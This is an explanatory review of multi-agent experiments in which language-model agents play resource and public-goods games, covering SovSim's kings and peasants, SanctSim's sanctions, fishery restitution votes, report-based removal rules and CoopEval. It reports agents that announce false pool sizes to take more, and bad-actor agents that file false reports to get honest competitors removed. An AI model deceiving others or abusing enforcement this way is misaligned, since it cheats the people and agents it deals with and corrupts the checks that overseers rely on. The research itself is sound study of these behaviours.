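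The option to misreport mainly changed who got the money. Among the first six models, kings announced a false figure in 108 of 115 months, though their instructions said the announcement did not have to be true. Most understated the pool, which encourages peasants to take less and leaves more for the king. The rulers' average share rose from 56% to 65% and payoffs became less equal, but the pool's average life fell only from 4.5 months to 3.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kings did not always take more after a false announcement. In one run, o3's king announced 80 when the pool held 120, and then took nothing.

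### Why a king is not an owner

A sole owner conserves because it can collect later what it leaves now. The king can take without limit but cannot keep the peasants out, and Ostrom treats taking from a resource and excluding others from it as separate rights. The king also cannot restrict how much the peasants take, whereas an agent that could enact laws alone would be able to. The peasants go before the king every month and can take 90 of the 120 units.

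If the peasants take 90, a king who takes the last 30 earns 10. A king who takes nothing earns 7.50 and the pool grows to 60, but the peasants can take all of it before the king's next turn. The king gains by leaving the 30 only if the peasants also hold back.

The peasants face the same problem in reverse. If they expect the king to take whatever is left, they can count only on what they take themselves, so each does best to take 30. Peasants running on o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 often reasoned this way, and the o4-mini peasants took more than their sustainable share in every month they played. Peasants can therefore ruin the pool before the king uses his unlimited right, because they expect him to use it.

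Other kings emptied the pool even though their peasants showed restraint. Gemma-3-27B's peasants never exceeded their sustainable share, but its king took everything in the first month. In one run, GPT-4o-mini's king took 72 of the remaining 78. It calculated its payoff for that month correctly but ignored later months, and reasoned that the 6 it left would allow for some regrowth. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount every time, so poor arithmetic, a common problem in GovSim, does not explain the king's choice.

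The prompts may have encouraged such short-sightedness. They included the formula for each agent's payoff "this month" and the number of months remaining, but no instruction to maximise earnings over the year. They also omitted the collapse threshold, so the king that left 6 had no information showing that this would end the game.

GPT-4o's kings looked further ahead. One took nothing in the first month to encourage the peasants to hold back, and the peasants then took moderate amounts. On average, GPT-4o's kings took about 20 or less until the last month and then about 75, on the grounds that there was no future regrowth to protect, so their earlier restraint seems to reflect patience more than generosity. Agents with equal rights also took more at the end. Llama-3.3-70B's citizens earned a total of 920 in every run, which is exactly what four agents earn if they take 15 each for eleven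 months and 30 each in the twelfth.

### Five runs and one set of payoffs

Borah ran the models at temperature zero, which makes a model choose its most probable answer almost every time, so five runs can provide little more information than one. For example, Gemini-3.1-Flash's groups under a king all lasted twelve months and each earned a total of 916. In other cases, the results varied too much for five runs to be conclusive, and no difference between games was statistically significant for o3 or o4-mini alone. The evidence is much stronger when the first six models are combined. On average, the shared resource lasted 3.2 months less under a boss than under equality, and 6.9 months less under a king.

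Borah repeated the equal game and the king game at three higher temperatures with two models. GPT-4o-mini's kings always destroyed the pool, but GPT-4o's preserved it in 80% to 100% of runs. Replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels also made almost no difference to either model, so the agents were probably not just role-playing a greedy king.

The payoff rule is a bigger concern, because SovSim uses only one. Money left in SovSim's pool pays everyone every month, so a group would earn the most by never taking anything, whereas a fish left in GovSim's lake earns nothing until someone catches it. GPT-4o agents with equal rights took less than their Llama counterparts and earned more (1,052 on average against 920), yet they get a lower efficiency score because SovSim treats a total of 60 taken each month as ideal. The rule also makes greed unusually unprofitable, since a king gains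 only about 8 cents from each extra dollar it takes, whereas a king in GovSim would keep the full value of each extra fish.

Because the king and the peasants in each group ran on the same model, the results also don't distinguish the effect of a bad king from that of pessimistic peasants. Pairing GPT-4o's patient king with o4-mini's peasants, and o4-mini's king with GPT-4o's peasants, would be an easy way to test this.

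### People as bosses and kings

SovSim's payoffs and roles come from *Bosses and Kings*, an experiment with people. Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) divided 280 undergraduates into 70 groups of four, and each group played one game once. The resource didn't regrow and there was no second month, so a king who cared only about money would have taken everything.

Among human players, groups with a king earned significantly less from the common pool than groups of equals or groups with a boss. Earnings did not differ significantly between groups with a boss and groups of equals, whereas in SovSim even a boss lowered the survival rate. The human peasants took an average of about 17 each, which left about 70 in the pool. The kings took about 48 of that and left the rest for everyone to share.

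Of the six models' kings, Llama-3.3-70B's behaved most like these people, taking 60 compared with a human average of 48.16. GPT-4o's king took 17.40 in the first month, little more than a third of what people took. Borah reports that GPT-4o's king was the closest, but this misreads 18.16 as the average human withdrawal. Cox and colleagues plotted 30 minus each king's withdrawal, so 18.16 is the amount by which the average king exceeded 30.

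The first month of SovSim is a poor comparison with the human game, because its king has eleven more months to plan for and the human kings had none. The last month is closer. GPT-4o's kings then took about 75, most or all of what remained, so they were greedier than people when they had no later months to plan for.

SovSim leaves out half of the human experiment. In that half, each person started with 10 dollars of their own and could contribute to a group fund, which tripled the money. A king could take the others' contributions. The possible earnings were the same as in the common-pool game, and the peasants left similar amounts within the king's reach. Yet kings took an average of only 0.63 from the contributions, whereas in the common-pool game they took 18.16 more than the peasants' limit. Cox and colleagues explain this by reciprocity. A peasant who contributes their own money does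 the king a favour, while one who takes from the common pool leaves the king with less than there was at the start. People may therefore hesitate to take what others have given up, even when the rules allow it. Nobody appears to have run the same comparison with language models.

Cox, Sadiraj and Walker (2024), in *Power asymmetry in repeated play of provision and appropriation games*, found that unequal power still lowered efficiency when groups of people played repeatedly, and that it did more harm when they took from a common fund than when they contributed to one.

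A powerful member can also help a group, depending on what the power allows. In *The Team Allocator Game* (Karakostas, Kocher and colleagues, 2021), teams of four students contributed to a fund for ten rounds, and in some teams one member owned the proceeds and could divide them however they liked. Most of these allocators gave large shares to contributors and nothing to non-contributors, though they could have kept everything, and in the standard version of the game both contributions and team earnings rose. SovSim's king cannot reward peasants who held back or withhold anything from those who did not, because whatever it leaves is split equally among all four agents.

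## Sanctions that members pay for: a public goods game with a choice of group

SovSim's king could not reward or punish individual peasants. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let every member of a group pay to reward or punish other members. In their simulation, SanctSim, seven agents running on the same language model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. The design follows a 2006 experiment with people by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions*.

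At the start of each round, every agent joins either a sanctioning group or a sanction-free group. It then receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to its group's pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among that group's members. Members of the sanctioning group then see what the others contributed and can spend up to 20 more tokens punishing or rewarding them. Each token spent on punishment takes 3 from the target, and each token spent on reward gives the recipient 1. Members keep whatever they do not spend.

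The agents cannot talk, and the program shuffles their labels every round, so no agent can build a reputation or take revenge on a particular rival. The contributions they see are accurate, which rules out punishment based on a false accusation. The agents are prompted for the best strategy but not told what it should achieve.

### Why each member wants someone else to pay

If all seven agents join the same group, each contributed token returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to every member. Compared with contributing all 20 tokens, an agent that keeps them gains

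$$20-\frac{1.6\times 20}{7}\approx 15.4.$$

Five punishment tokens would take away 15, which still leaves the free rider slightly ahead. Six would take away 18 and make free riding a loss.

The six other members could each pay for one of these tokens. If the free rider then contributes its 20 tokens in the next round, each of them gains about 4.6, which is more than the punishment token cost. But a member that pays nothing gains the same 4.6 if the others pay enough. If one of the six holds back, hoping another will pay extra, the free rider may receive only five punishment tokens, and free riding still earns more than contributing. A single member could buy all six, but the free rider would have to contribute fully for two rounds before that member recovered the cost.

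Enforcement is therefore a public good too, and economists call the temptation to leave it to others the second-order free-rider problem. The temptation is strongest in the last round, round 15, because the punisher cannot benefit from later contributions. Selfish agents would not punish then, so nobody has to fear punishment. If everyone foresees this, punishing in round 14 cannot change what happens next either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Selfish agents who all reason this way never punish or contribute.

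An agent would have to receive 16 reward tokens to make up for the 15.4 tokens it gives up by contributing, and every contributor would need them in every round. A threat of punishment costs nothing as long as everyone contributes. But a reward only moves a token from one member to another, while each punishment token leaves the group 4 tokens poorer.

### Four patterns of behaviour

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested four models that answer directly and three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They ran one reasoning model, o3-mini, at three levels of effort. In the table, a free rider is an agent that contributed 5 tokens or fewer in a round.

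| Model | Average contribution | Chose sanctioning group | Free riders | Punishments per reward | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
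| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

These are averages over five runs, except for o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini, which were so expensive that the researchers ran each only once.

The four models that answer directly became more cooperative over time. One Llama agent contributed 10 tokens in the first round, 18 in the third and 20 by the sixth. o1-mini became less cooperative. One of its agents joined the sanctioning group in round 1, contributed 10 tokens, and reported a payoff of about −10.7 after other members punished it. It then moved to the sanction-free group and contributed nothing, and in round 6 it still cited that first loss as a reason to stay away. The option to leave weakens the threat of punishment,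 because a free rider can escape it without changing its behaviour.

At low and medium effort, o3-mini hardly changed its contributions. One medium-effort agent joined the sanctioning group in all 15 rounds, contributed 10 tokens each time and never punished or rewarded anyone, because everyone else was also contributing 10. Each agent in such a group earns 46 tokens a round, instead of the 52 that full contributions would bring. The members could have used sanctions to push contributions higher, but they treated 10 tokens as the standard.

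The remaining two, o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini, swung between cooperation and free riding. One o1-preview agent left the sanctioning group for a safe 40 tokens a round, later returned, and earned 66 in round 9, helped by 19 reward tokens from other members. In round 14, after cooperation had declined, it worked out that a lone member of the sanctioning group should contribute everything, since it would get back 1.6 tokens for each token it contributed. This reasoning was correct for SanctSim, but the human experiment did not let a lone member contribute.

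High contributions did not guarantee high payoffs. If nobody contributes, punishes or rewards, every agent earns 40 tokens a round, and both o1-mini and high-effort o3-mini earned less than that. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the agents' combined earnings, and rewards don't change the total, so only punishment can bring the average below 40. High-effort o3-mini contributed enough to earn about 47.5 tokens per agent without punishment, so punishment reduced its earnings by more than 10 tokens per agent per round. By the same calculation, punishment reduced Llama's earnings by about 4.4 tokens and GPT-4o's by almost nothing, so GPT-4o earned the most even though it contributed 5 tokens less than Llama.

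### How people came to accept sanctions

In the human experiment, groups of 12 people played 30 rounds under nearly the same rules. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) gives the original results alongside its own.

| Gürerk and colleagues' participants | Sanctioning group | Sanction-free group |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing it in round 1 | 36.9% | 63.1% |
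| Share choosing it in round 30 | 92.9% | 7.1% |
| Average contribution in round 30 | 19.3 | 3.2 |
| Average payoff before round 5 | 36.7 | 42.6 |
| Average payoff after round 5 | 47.1 | 41.4 |

At first, most people avoided the sanctioning group, and those who joined it earned less. The group became the better choice only after its members started to contribute more. About 22% of its high contributors punished others, so a minority bore most of the cost of enforcement. Members who were punished tended to contribute more in the next round.

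Lo Iacono and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. The main result held fully in five of them and more weakly in Oxford and Warsaw. The early reluctance to join the sanctioning group replicated less well, since more than half of the participants in every city chose that group in the first round. In all seven cities, however, the sanctioning group earned less at first, so joining it early meant a temporary loss.

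Like people, Llama and DeepSeek-V3 ended up in the sanctioning group, but they rarely had to move there because they chose it almost every time from the start. To enforce cooperation, people assigned 1.66 punishments for every reward, while every model assigned more rewards than punishments, and GPT-4o almost never punished. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues question whether the models understand deterrence at all.

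The ratio alone is weak evidence for that doubt, because a group in which everyone contributes has nobody to punish, and most of o1-mini's free riders were in the sanction-free group, where nobody could punish them. How Llama's agents used rewards is stronger evidence. One proposed rewarding all members equally for their full contributions. Equal rewards cancel out, and they encourage contributions only if the agents would withhold them from a free rider.

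### Did the sanctions raise contributions?

Llama's agents chose the sanctioning group and contributed generously, while o1-mini's mostly did neither. Because the agents picked their own groups, sanctions may not have caused the difference in contributions. A model that tends to cooperate might contribute a lot under any rules and also be more likely to choose a group that enforces cooperation.

The extra 20 tokens do not explain why agents joined the sanctioning group, because both groups received them. The published payoff formula gives them only to the sanctioning group, which would be a strong reason to join, since moving from universal free riding to full cooperation is worth only 12 tokens. But the sample records show sanction-free agents receiving the 20 tokens too, as participants did in the human experiment. The averages also show this, because o1-mini's agents chose the sanction-free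 group 72% of the time and contributed so little that they could not have averaged 39.8 tokens unless that group received the extra 20.

Models that chose the sanctioning group more often did not always contribute more. GPT-4o-mini chose it only 59% of the time, yet it contributed more than DeepSeek-V3 and never free-rode. Medium-effort o3-mini was always in the sanctioning group but contributed only 11 tokens.

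The researchers also cut the effect of a punishment token from 3 tokens to 1. Deterring a free rider would then have taken 16 punishment tokens, but Llama still contributed 18.8 tokens on average. When they instead tripled the cost of punishing, it contributed 18.5. Each figure comes from a single run, but the threat of punishment doesn't seem to be the main reason Llama contributed.

Llama's agents may have contributed partly because they misjudged their incentives. One wrote that giving everything would maximise the project's earnings and, by extension, its own. This is false within a single round, because each token returns only 0.23 to the agent that gives it, though it could be true over several rounds if generosity attracts rewards or encourages others to contribute. When explaining their choice of group, o1-mini's agents mentioned maximising their payoff in roughly 94% of cases, about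 as often as the cooperative models' agents did, so the two kinds of agent seem to have differed more in their strategies than in their goals.

### Punishment without a choice of group

Two later studies avoid the selection problem by assigning the rules. In both, four agents receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds, and each contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to every member. In some groups, members can also punish each other, at the same price of 1 token for every 3 removed.

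Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model. In the human experiments he uses for comparison, the option to punish raised the average final contribution from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. With the models, it lowered the final contribution at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Three of the six models directed more punishment at members who had contributed more. Some people do this too, often in retaliation for being punished, but the models' punishments were almost unrelated to the punishment they had received. Only the largest model clearly directed its punishment at low contributors, and its contributions still did not rise.

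Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that the option to punish significantly reduced final contributions in four of nine small open models, in one case by more than 10 of the 20 tokens. The models that spent the most on punishment saw the largest falls, and the two that never punished contributed the same as before. Without punishment, several of his models were contributing nearly everything by the last round, when people usually contribute very little, so these models had little room to improve. This ceiling cannot explain Teo's results, because his models contributed between 8 and 16 tokens without punishment.

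Neither study shows what Llama-3.3-70B or a current frontier model would do, since the largest model in either has 32 billion parameters. Punishment can also work among LLM agents. *Bias Cascade* (2026) describes a case in which agents punished free riders, who then contributed more. But the results from small models suggest that giving LLM agents the ability to punish each other is not enough to make them cooperate better. The agents also have to choose the right targets, and the targets have to respond by contributing more.

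Badly used sanctions may also do great harm in a market. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) had 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents barter goods for 200 rounds. An agent could take a partner's goods without delivering its own, and the prompt told every agent to care only about its own total. The researchers also added programmed cheats in three waves, starting in round 51. With communication alone, honest agents earned an average of 1,209 over the run. When agents could also pay to punish each other anonymously, again at 1 for 3, honest agents averaged 685, the lowest under any of the study's eight sets of rules.

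Ng and Shen attribute the poor result to agents leaving the punishing to others, but that can't fully explain it. Sanctions that nobody uses cost nothing and should leave earnings about the same, yet honest agents earned 189 with sanctions and 318 without in the first 50 rounds, before any of the cheats arrived. The agents may have spent heavily on punishing each other, or the threat of punishment may have discouraged them from trading. With only one run for each set of rules, some of the gap could also be chance. The same model had joined SanctSim's sanctioning group 98.5% of the time and contributed well, but it was not prompted to be selfish there.

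An enforcer may be more willing to pay if others can see it do so. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) studied LLM agents that could punish wrongdoing as third parties. They punished significantly less often when anonymous, but still punished a substantial amount. SanctSim's shuffled labels remove this motive, since an agent that pays to enforce cooperation in one round gets no credit for it in the next.

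### Reasoning models after 2025

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, o3-mini's average contribution rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6. Payoffs fell from 43.7 to 37.0 as more of the tokens were spent on punishment. The high-effort figures come from one run, so the trend is uncertain, but it does not support the claim that more reasoning means smaller contributions, despite the title's suggestion that reasoning itself makes models less cooperative. Comparing the three o3-mini settings isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing Llama with o1-mini, which also differ in developer and training data. The experiments ran between January and March 2025, and developers have since replaced all the reasoning models tested.

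Li and Shirado, in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), did find the expected contrast between two models from the same developer, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. They had groups of four, in every combination of the two models, play a repeated public goods game. Groups that included o1 drifted towards lower cooperation and earned less in total. In related games, reasoning also made models less willing to punish those who broke a norm, so it could weaken both contributions and their enforcement.

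Later results make a simple division between reasoning and other models look less useful. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven providers in 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each side gains by betraying the other, Anthropic's models cooperated 69% to 72% of the time and Google's 8% to 57%. *CoopEval*, a separate 2026 benchmark, found that newer models defect with or without reasoning when no rule enforces cooperation. Researchers have not yet repeated SanctSim's choice of groups with models of this generation, so it is unclear whether these models would join the sanctioning group or pay to punish others once in it.

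## Enforcement against bad actors: returned catches and false reports

In SanctSim, all the agents in a group ran on the same model and read the same instructions, so none of them started out working against the others. Two experiments from 2026 put bad actors among cooperative agents and gave the group a formal way to act against them. In one, a fishery, agents could vote to return an overfisher's catch to the lake, and groups with this power did much better. In the other, agents could report each other for breaking rules, and the bad actors used this power to get rid of honest competitors.

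### A vote that puts the fish back

In the fishing game of *Restitution Over Deterrence*, a single hostile agent, such as a greedy outsider, emptied the lake within two to three rounds, and the other agents could not stop it with social pressure. GovSim's newcomer did less damage. A third of the GPT-4o groups that Piatti and colleagues tested still kept fish in their lake through the year.

The researchers then let the agents vote to sanction a member. A majority vote immediately returned that member's catch to the lake. Results improved by 2.7 to 4.3 times across four model families, and the improvement was statistically significant with eight random seeds. Ejecting the outsider or returning its catch after a delay was less effective.

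The study's abstract does not specify what improved. It could have been the total catch, the remaining stock or how long the lake lasted. If it was how long the lake lasted, groups that had lasted two or three rounds would have lasted between 5 and 13. The abstract also gives no figures for ejection or delay, so the size of their disadvantage is unknown.

### Why a late return is worth less

The abstract doesn't explain why returning the catch immediately works better. The way fish regrow in GovSim may explain it, if this lake regrows in the same way. Suppose four agents each take 10 tons from a full lake of 100 tons and an outsider takes 50.

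| Response | Left in the lake before regrowth | Stock next month |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 20 |
| Eject the outsider | 10 | 20 |
| Return its catch after regrowth | 10 | 70 |
| Return its catch before regrowth | 60 | 100 |

Ejecting the outsider prevents another theft but leaves the lake nearly empty. The four remaining agents would have to stop fishing for three months to refill it, or live on 2.5 tons each. Returning the catch late restores the fish but not the young they would have produced. If the outsider takes all 60 remaining tons instead of 50, the lake collapses that month and the game ends, so only an immediate return can save it.

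Returning the catch immediately protects the lake even if the outsider never learns. The outsider can take 50 tons every month and lose them every month, while the other four agents keep fishing a full lake. A fine deducted from the outsider's earnings puts no fish back, so it would help only if it changed the outsider's behaviour. The vote may also discourage overfishing, since the sanctioned agent loses its whole catch and would have earned more by taking 10 tons.

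The abstract mentions no charge for voting. If voting was free, the agents had less reason than SanctSim's members to leave enforcement to others. But a majority could also misuse the vote by returning an honest agent's catch. If the lake holds 50 tons and five agents each take a sustainable 5 tons, returning one agent's catch would raise the next month's stock from 50 tons to 60. The abstract reports no test of such votes, and the hostile agent was always outnumbered.

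### Two models that talked the outsider down

Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider through conversation alone. *Restitution Over Deterrence* contrasts them with the other models and concludes that formal enforcement works because it does not rely on social responsiveness. This is plausible for the outsider, because the program moves the fish whether or not the outsider agrees, but the other agents still have to notice the overfishing and vote against it.

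It is less clear whether the group members or the outsider made the difference in the Claude groups. If the outsider also ran on Claude, it may have been unusually easy to persuade, and the same appeals might fail with an outsider running on another model. Placing a Claude outsider among agents running on another model, and the reverse, would separate the two explanations.

### When every accusation leads to removal

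An agent that loses one month's catch to a mistaken vote can fish again the next month. An innocent agent that is permanently removed loses everything it would have earned later, and its competitors may gain from its absence. The second experiment tested what happens when any agent can trigger permanent removal by reporting another.

The researchers built three settings, each lasting up to 15 rounds. In a social media market, every agent writes one post per round to advertise a product, and 64 simulated users each choose a favourite or abstain. Its rules follow Meta's advertising policies, which forbid deception and hateful content. In a chatbot market, agents compete in pairs to answer the same request, and five simulated users vote on each pair. Its rules follow OpenAI's usage policies. The third setting is a fishery adapted from GovSim, with 3,000 fish and a limit of 100 per agent per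 round. Its rules call for sustainable fishing and honest reporting of catches but do not specify a sustainable amount.

The researchers created bad actors in two ways. They trained some copies of a Qwen3 model on bad advice and insecure code, neither of which involved reporting. They instructed others to win at any cost. One version of these instructions did not mention enforcement, another hinted at using it against competitors, and a third told the agents to use it that way.

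Under the simplest rule, the system removes every agent that anyone reports. Reports are anonymous, and false ones carry no penalty. In the two markets, the trained bad actors filed more false reports than accurate ones. Some wrote in their reasoning that they were reporting an agent to eliminate a competitor, though neither their training nor their instructions had suggested doing this.

To compare rules, the researchers tracked the shares of rule breakers and compliant agents removed as each run went on. They plotted the first share against the second and divided the area under the curve by the area that random removals would produce over the same range, so a score of 1 is no better than chance. If the curve is a straight line, the score is the ratio of the two shares, so a rule that removes 60% of rule breakers and 20% of compliant agents scores 3.

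With the trained bad actors, the simplest rule scored 1.10 in the chatbot market and 1.33 in the social media market, meaning it removed good agents almost as readily as bad ones. In the fishery it scored 3.14. The same pattern appeared with a different model, GPT-OSS-120B. Increasing the number of agents in the markets from 16 to 64 hardly changed how often bad agents filed false reports.

A change to the agents' instructions complicates the chatbot result. Agents filed few reports in early trials, so the researchers added a reminder for all agents to think about improving their position on the leaderboard and about whether their last opponent had broken a rule worth reporting. Putting these together may have encouraged some agents to connect reporting with their leaderboard position.

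### Why fishers mostly reported real offenders

Agents in this fishery can easily spot overfishing because each one learns how much the others caught in the previous round. Deception in an advertisement is harder to recognise, since the reader may not know the product.

The incentives also differ. Removing an agent that takes 100 fish per round leaves up to 100 more for the others, while removing one that takes 20 leaves only up to 20 more, so the most profitable agent to remove is often the one breaking the rules. In the social media market, an honest advertiser with popular posts takes as many users from its competitors as a dishonest one, so a bad actor gains as much by reporting the honest advertiser as the dishonest one.

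A larger number of offenders does not seem to be the reason, at least compared with the chatbot market. In samples from the two settings, the automatic grader found violations by 55% of the fishers and 56% of the chatbots.

These advantages did not protect the fishery from agents with aggressive instructions. Even when the instructions left out enforcement, the simplest rule scored 0.81, worse than removing agents at random. With deliberately hostile agents, fishery runs could end within three rounds because false reports got most of the group removed before overfishing had much effect.

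### Checking reports and punishing false ones

One remedy is to check a report before acting on it. The researchers had a very small language model (0.6 billion parameters) read the accused agent's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's reason. The system removed the accused only if the model found a clear violation. This improved the score in eleven of the twelve combinations of setting and bad actor, and left it unchanged to two decimal places in the other. However, every report required a check, and a bad actor could file another false report in the next round without penalty.

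The researchers then tried removing any agent whose report the checker rejected. This worked very well against bad actors that constantly filed false reports, because those reports got them removed. It also removed honest agents that had made a mistake or whose accurate report the checker had rejected. With the trained bad actors in the chatbot market, this rule scored 0.72, the lowest of any rule that used a checker.

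Ng and Shen also penalised false accusations in their barter market, where a cheated agent could take its case to a court. An agent lost 1 unit of utility, the measure of its earnings, when it filed a complaint, and another 2 if the complaint was false or invalid. A guilty defendant lost 5 and the victim received 3. Honest agents earned an average of 852 over the run with the court, compared with 1,209 when they could only talk. Ng and Shen explain that the fee and the risk of a fine discouraged complaints, so the court rarely punished anyone.

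A victim with a good case should still have filed a complaint. It would gain 2 by winning and lose 3 by losing, so filing was worthwhile if the chance of winning was above 60%, and the court could check the public record of trades. The fine for cheating was probably also too small. Each stolen unit was worth 3 to the agent that consumed it, so a thief that took two units gained 6 and paid only 5 if convicted. The agents programmed to cheat would have continued whatever the fine.

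Fear of filing complaints cannot explain the whole loss, however, because honest agents were already earning about a third less with a court than without one before the programmed cheats arrived. Their earnings were also lower before the cheats arrived under paid punishment in the same market. Honest agents earned 1,288 under an automatic regulator that warned, fined and suspended agents without waiting for complaints, slightly more than with communication alone.

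### A reliability score for each reporter

The researchers who studied false reports found a less drastic way to discourage them, which is to give less weight to agents that have filed them before. Each agent has a reliability score,

$$\rho=\frac{2+v}{3+v+3\,\frac{f(f+1)}{2}},$$

where $v$ is the number of its reports that the checker has upheld and $f$ the number it has rejected. An agent with no record starts at 2/3. The system uses the scores as follows:

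1. When an agent reports another, the system adds the reporter's score to a running total of suspicion against the accused.
2. Once the total reaches 2/3, the small model checks the accused agent's recent actions. A single report from an agent with no record is enough to trigger a check.
3. If the checker finds a clear violation, the system removes the accused and adds a valid report to the record of every agent that contributed to the total. If not, the accused stays and the system adds a false report to their records.
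4. The suspicion total then returns to zero.

An agent's first false report adds 3 to the bottom of the fraction, its second adds 6 and its third adds 9. The researchers also tested a milder formula in which every false report adds 1. The table shows how quickly an agent with no valid reports loses influence under each formula, and how many valid reports it would need to regain its starting score.

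| False reports | Score, equal penalties | Score, growing penalties | Valid reports to recover, equal | Valid reports to recover, growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 6 | 36 |

If every false report carries the same penalty, a bad actor can file one false report for every two valid ones and keep its starting score indefinitely, so five out of 15 reports can be false. With growing penalties, only one out of 15 can be.

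Under growing penalties, a false report never removes the agent that filed it, so an honest agent that makes a mistake loses influence but stays in the game. In the social media market with aggressive bad actors, growing penalties removed about the same share of rule breakers as the rule that expelled false reporters, but the expulsion rule removed about twice the share of compliant agents.

### Where the reliability score loses

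The next table gives the scores for all five rules. "Trained" refers to the bad actors trained on bad advice and insecure code, and the other labels describe the instructions.

| Setting and bad actors | Remove all reported | Check first | Also expel false reporters | Equal penalties | Growing penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, trained | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Social media, aggressive | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
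| Social media, hinted abuse | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Social media, explicit abuse | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbot, trained | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbot, aggressive | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbot, hinted abuse | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbot, explicit abuse | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, trained | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
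| Fishery, aggressive | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery, hinted abuse | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery, explicit abuse | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

Growing penalties ranked first in four of the twelve rows, second in seven and a close third in one. Expelling false reporters ranked first in five rows, all with bad actors whose instructions encouraged abuse, so it would be the better choice for an operator that knew it faced such agents. Growing penalties never scored below 1.77, which is a good reason to choose them if the operator doesn't know.

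The results vary too much between runs for small differences in score to matter. In the social media market with trained bad actors, growing penalties scored 2.76 in an experiment with eight random seeds and 3.40 in another with four. The very low scores for the simplest rule are more convincing because they recur across settings.

The grader that decided who had broken the rules could read the agents' private reasoning, while the checker saw only their actions. An agent that planned to deceive could therefore count as a rule breaker even if it did nothing in public that other agents could report.

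In eight of the twelve combinations, growing penalties required fewer checks than checking every report. They required more in the other four, by as much as 71% in the social media market when the bad actors' instructions explicitly encouraged abuse.

In a longer run, any agent that keeps making occasional mistakes would eventually lose its influence, because the penalty for false reports grows with the square of their number while the credit for valid ones grows only linearly. An honest agent with 285 valid reports and 15 mistaken ones would score 0.44, less than a newcomer with no reports. The checker's own mistakes would also count against the honest agent. This weakness hardly matters in 15 rounds, but a permanent market would need a way for old mistakes to expire.

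## Contracts and mediators in four social dilemmas

Votes and reports deal with agents that have already done harm. Agents can also commit in advance, by signing a contract or by handing their decisions to a mediator that cooperates only if the others hand over theirs too. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these arrangements with two older remedies for selfishness, repeated play and reputation. The same models played the same four games under each arrangement, so differences in the results come mostly from the rules.

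### Four games without rules

In each of these social dilemmas, the players choose at the same time.

- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing.
- In the public goods game, three players each keep or contribute one unit, and each contributed unit returns half a unit to every player.
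- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2 and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Two sellers who both name 5 earn 5 each, but one that drops to 4 earns 6. Each then has a reason to undercut the other until both reach 2.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest 4 points with a second player, who multiplies the money by four and decides whether to share the returns. Both earn 10 if the first invests and the second shares. If the second keeps everything, it earns 20 and the investor gets nothing. If neither cooperates, they earn 4 each.

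The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, which counted as two models because it played both with and without reasoning. Every combination of models played three times, and together they made more than 50,000 decisions. Each agent was told to maximise its own points. The prompt used neutral labels for the actions so that the models would not recognise the games, but Gemini still identified the prisoner's dilemma in one published sample.

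With no mechanism in place, all the recent models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, though it kept its unit in roughly 80% of the public goods games. Gemini defected even with its reasoning switched off, and Qwen, which is not a reasoning model, also defected. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that this is because developers now train all their models on text written by reasoning models.

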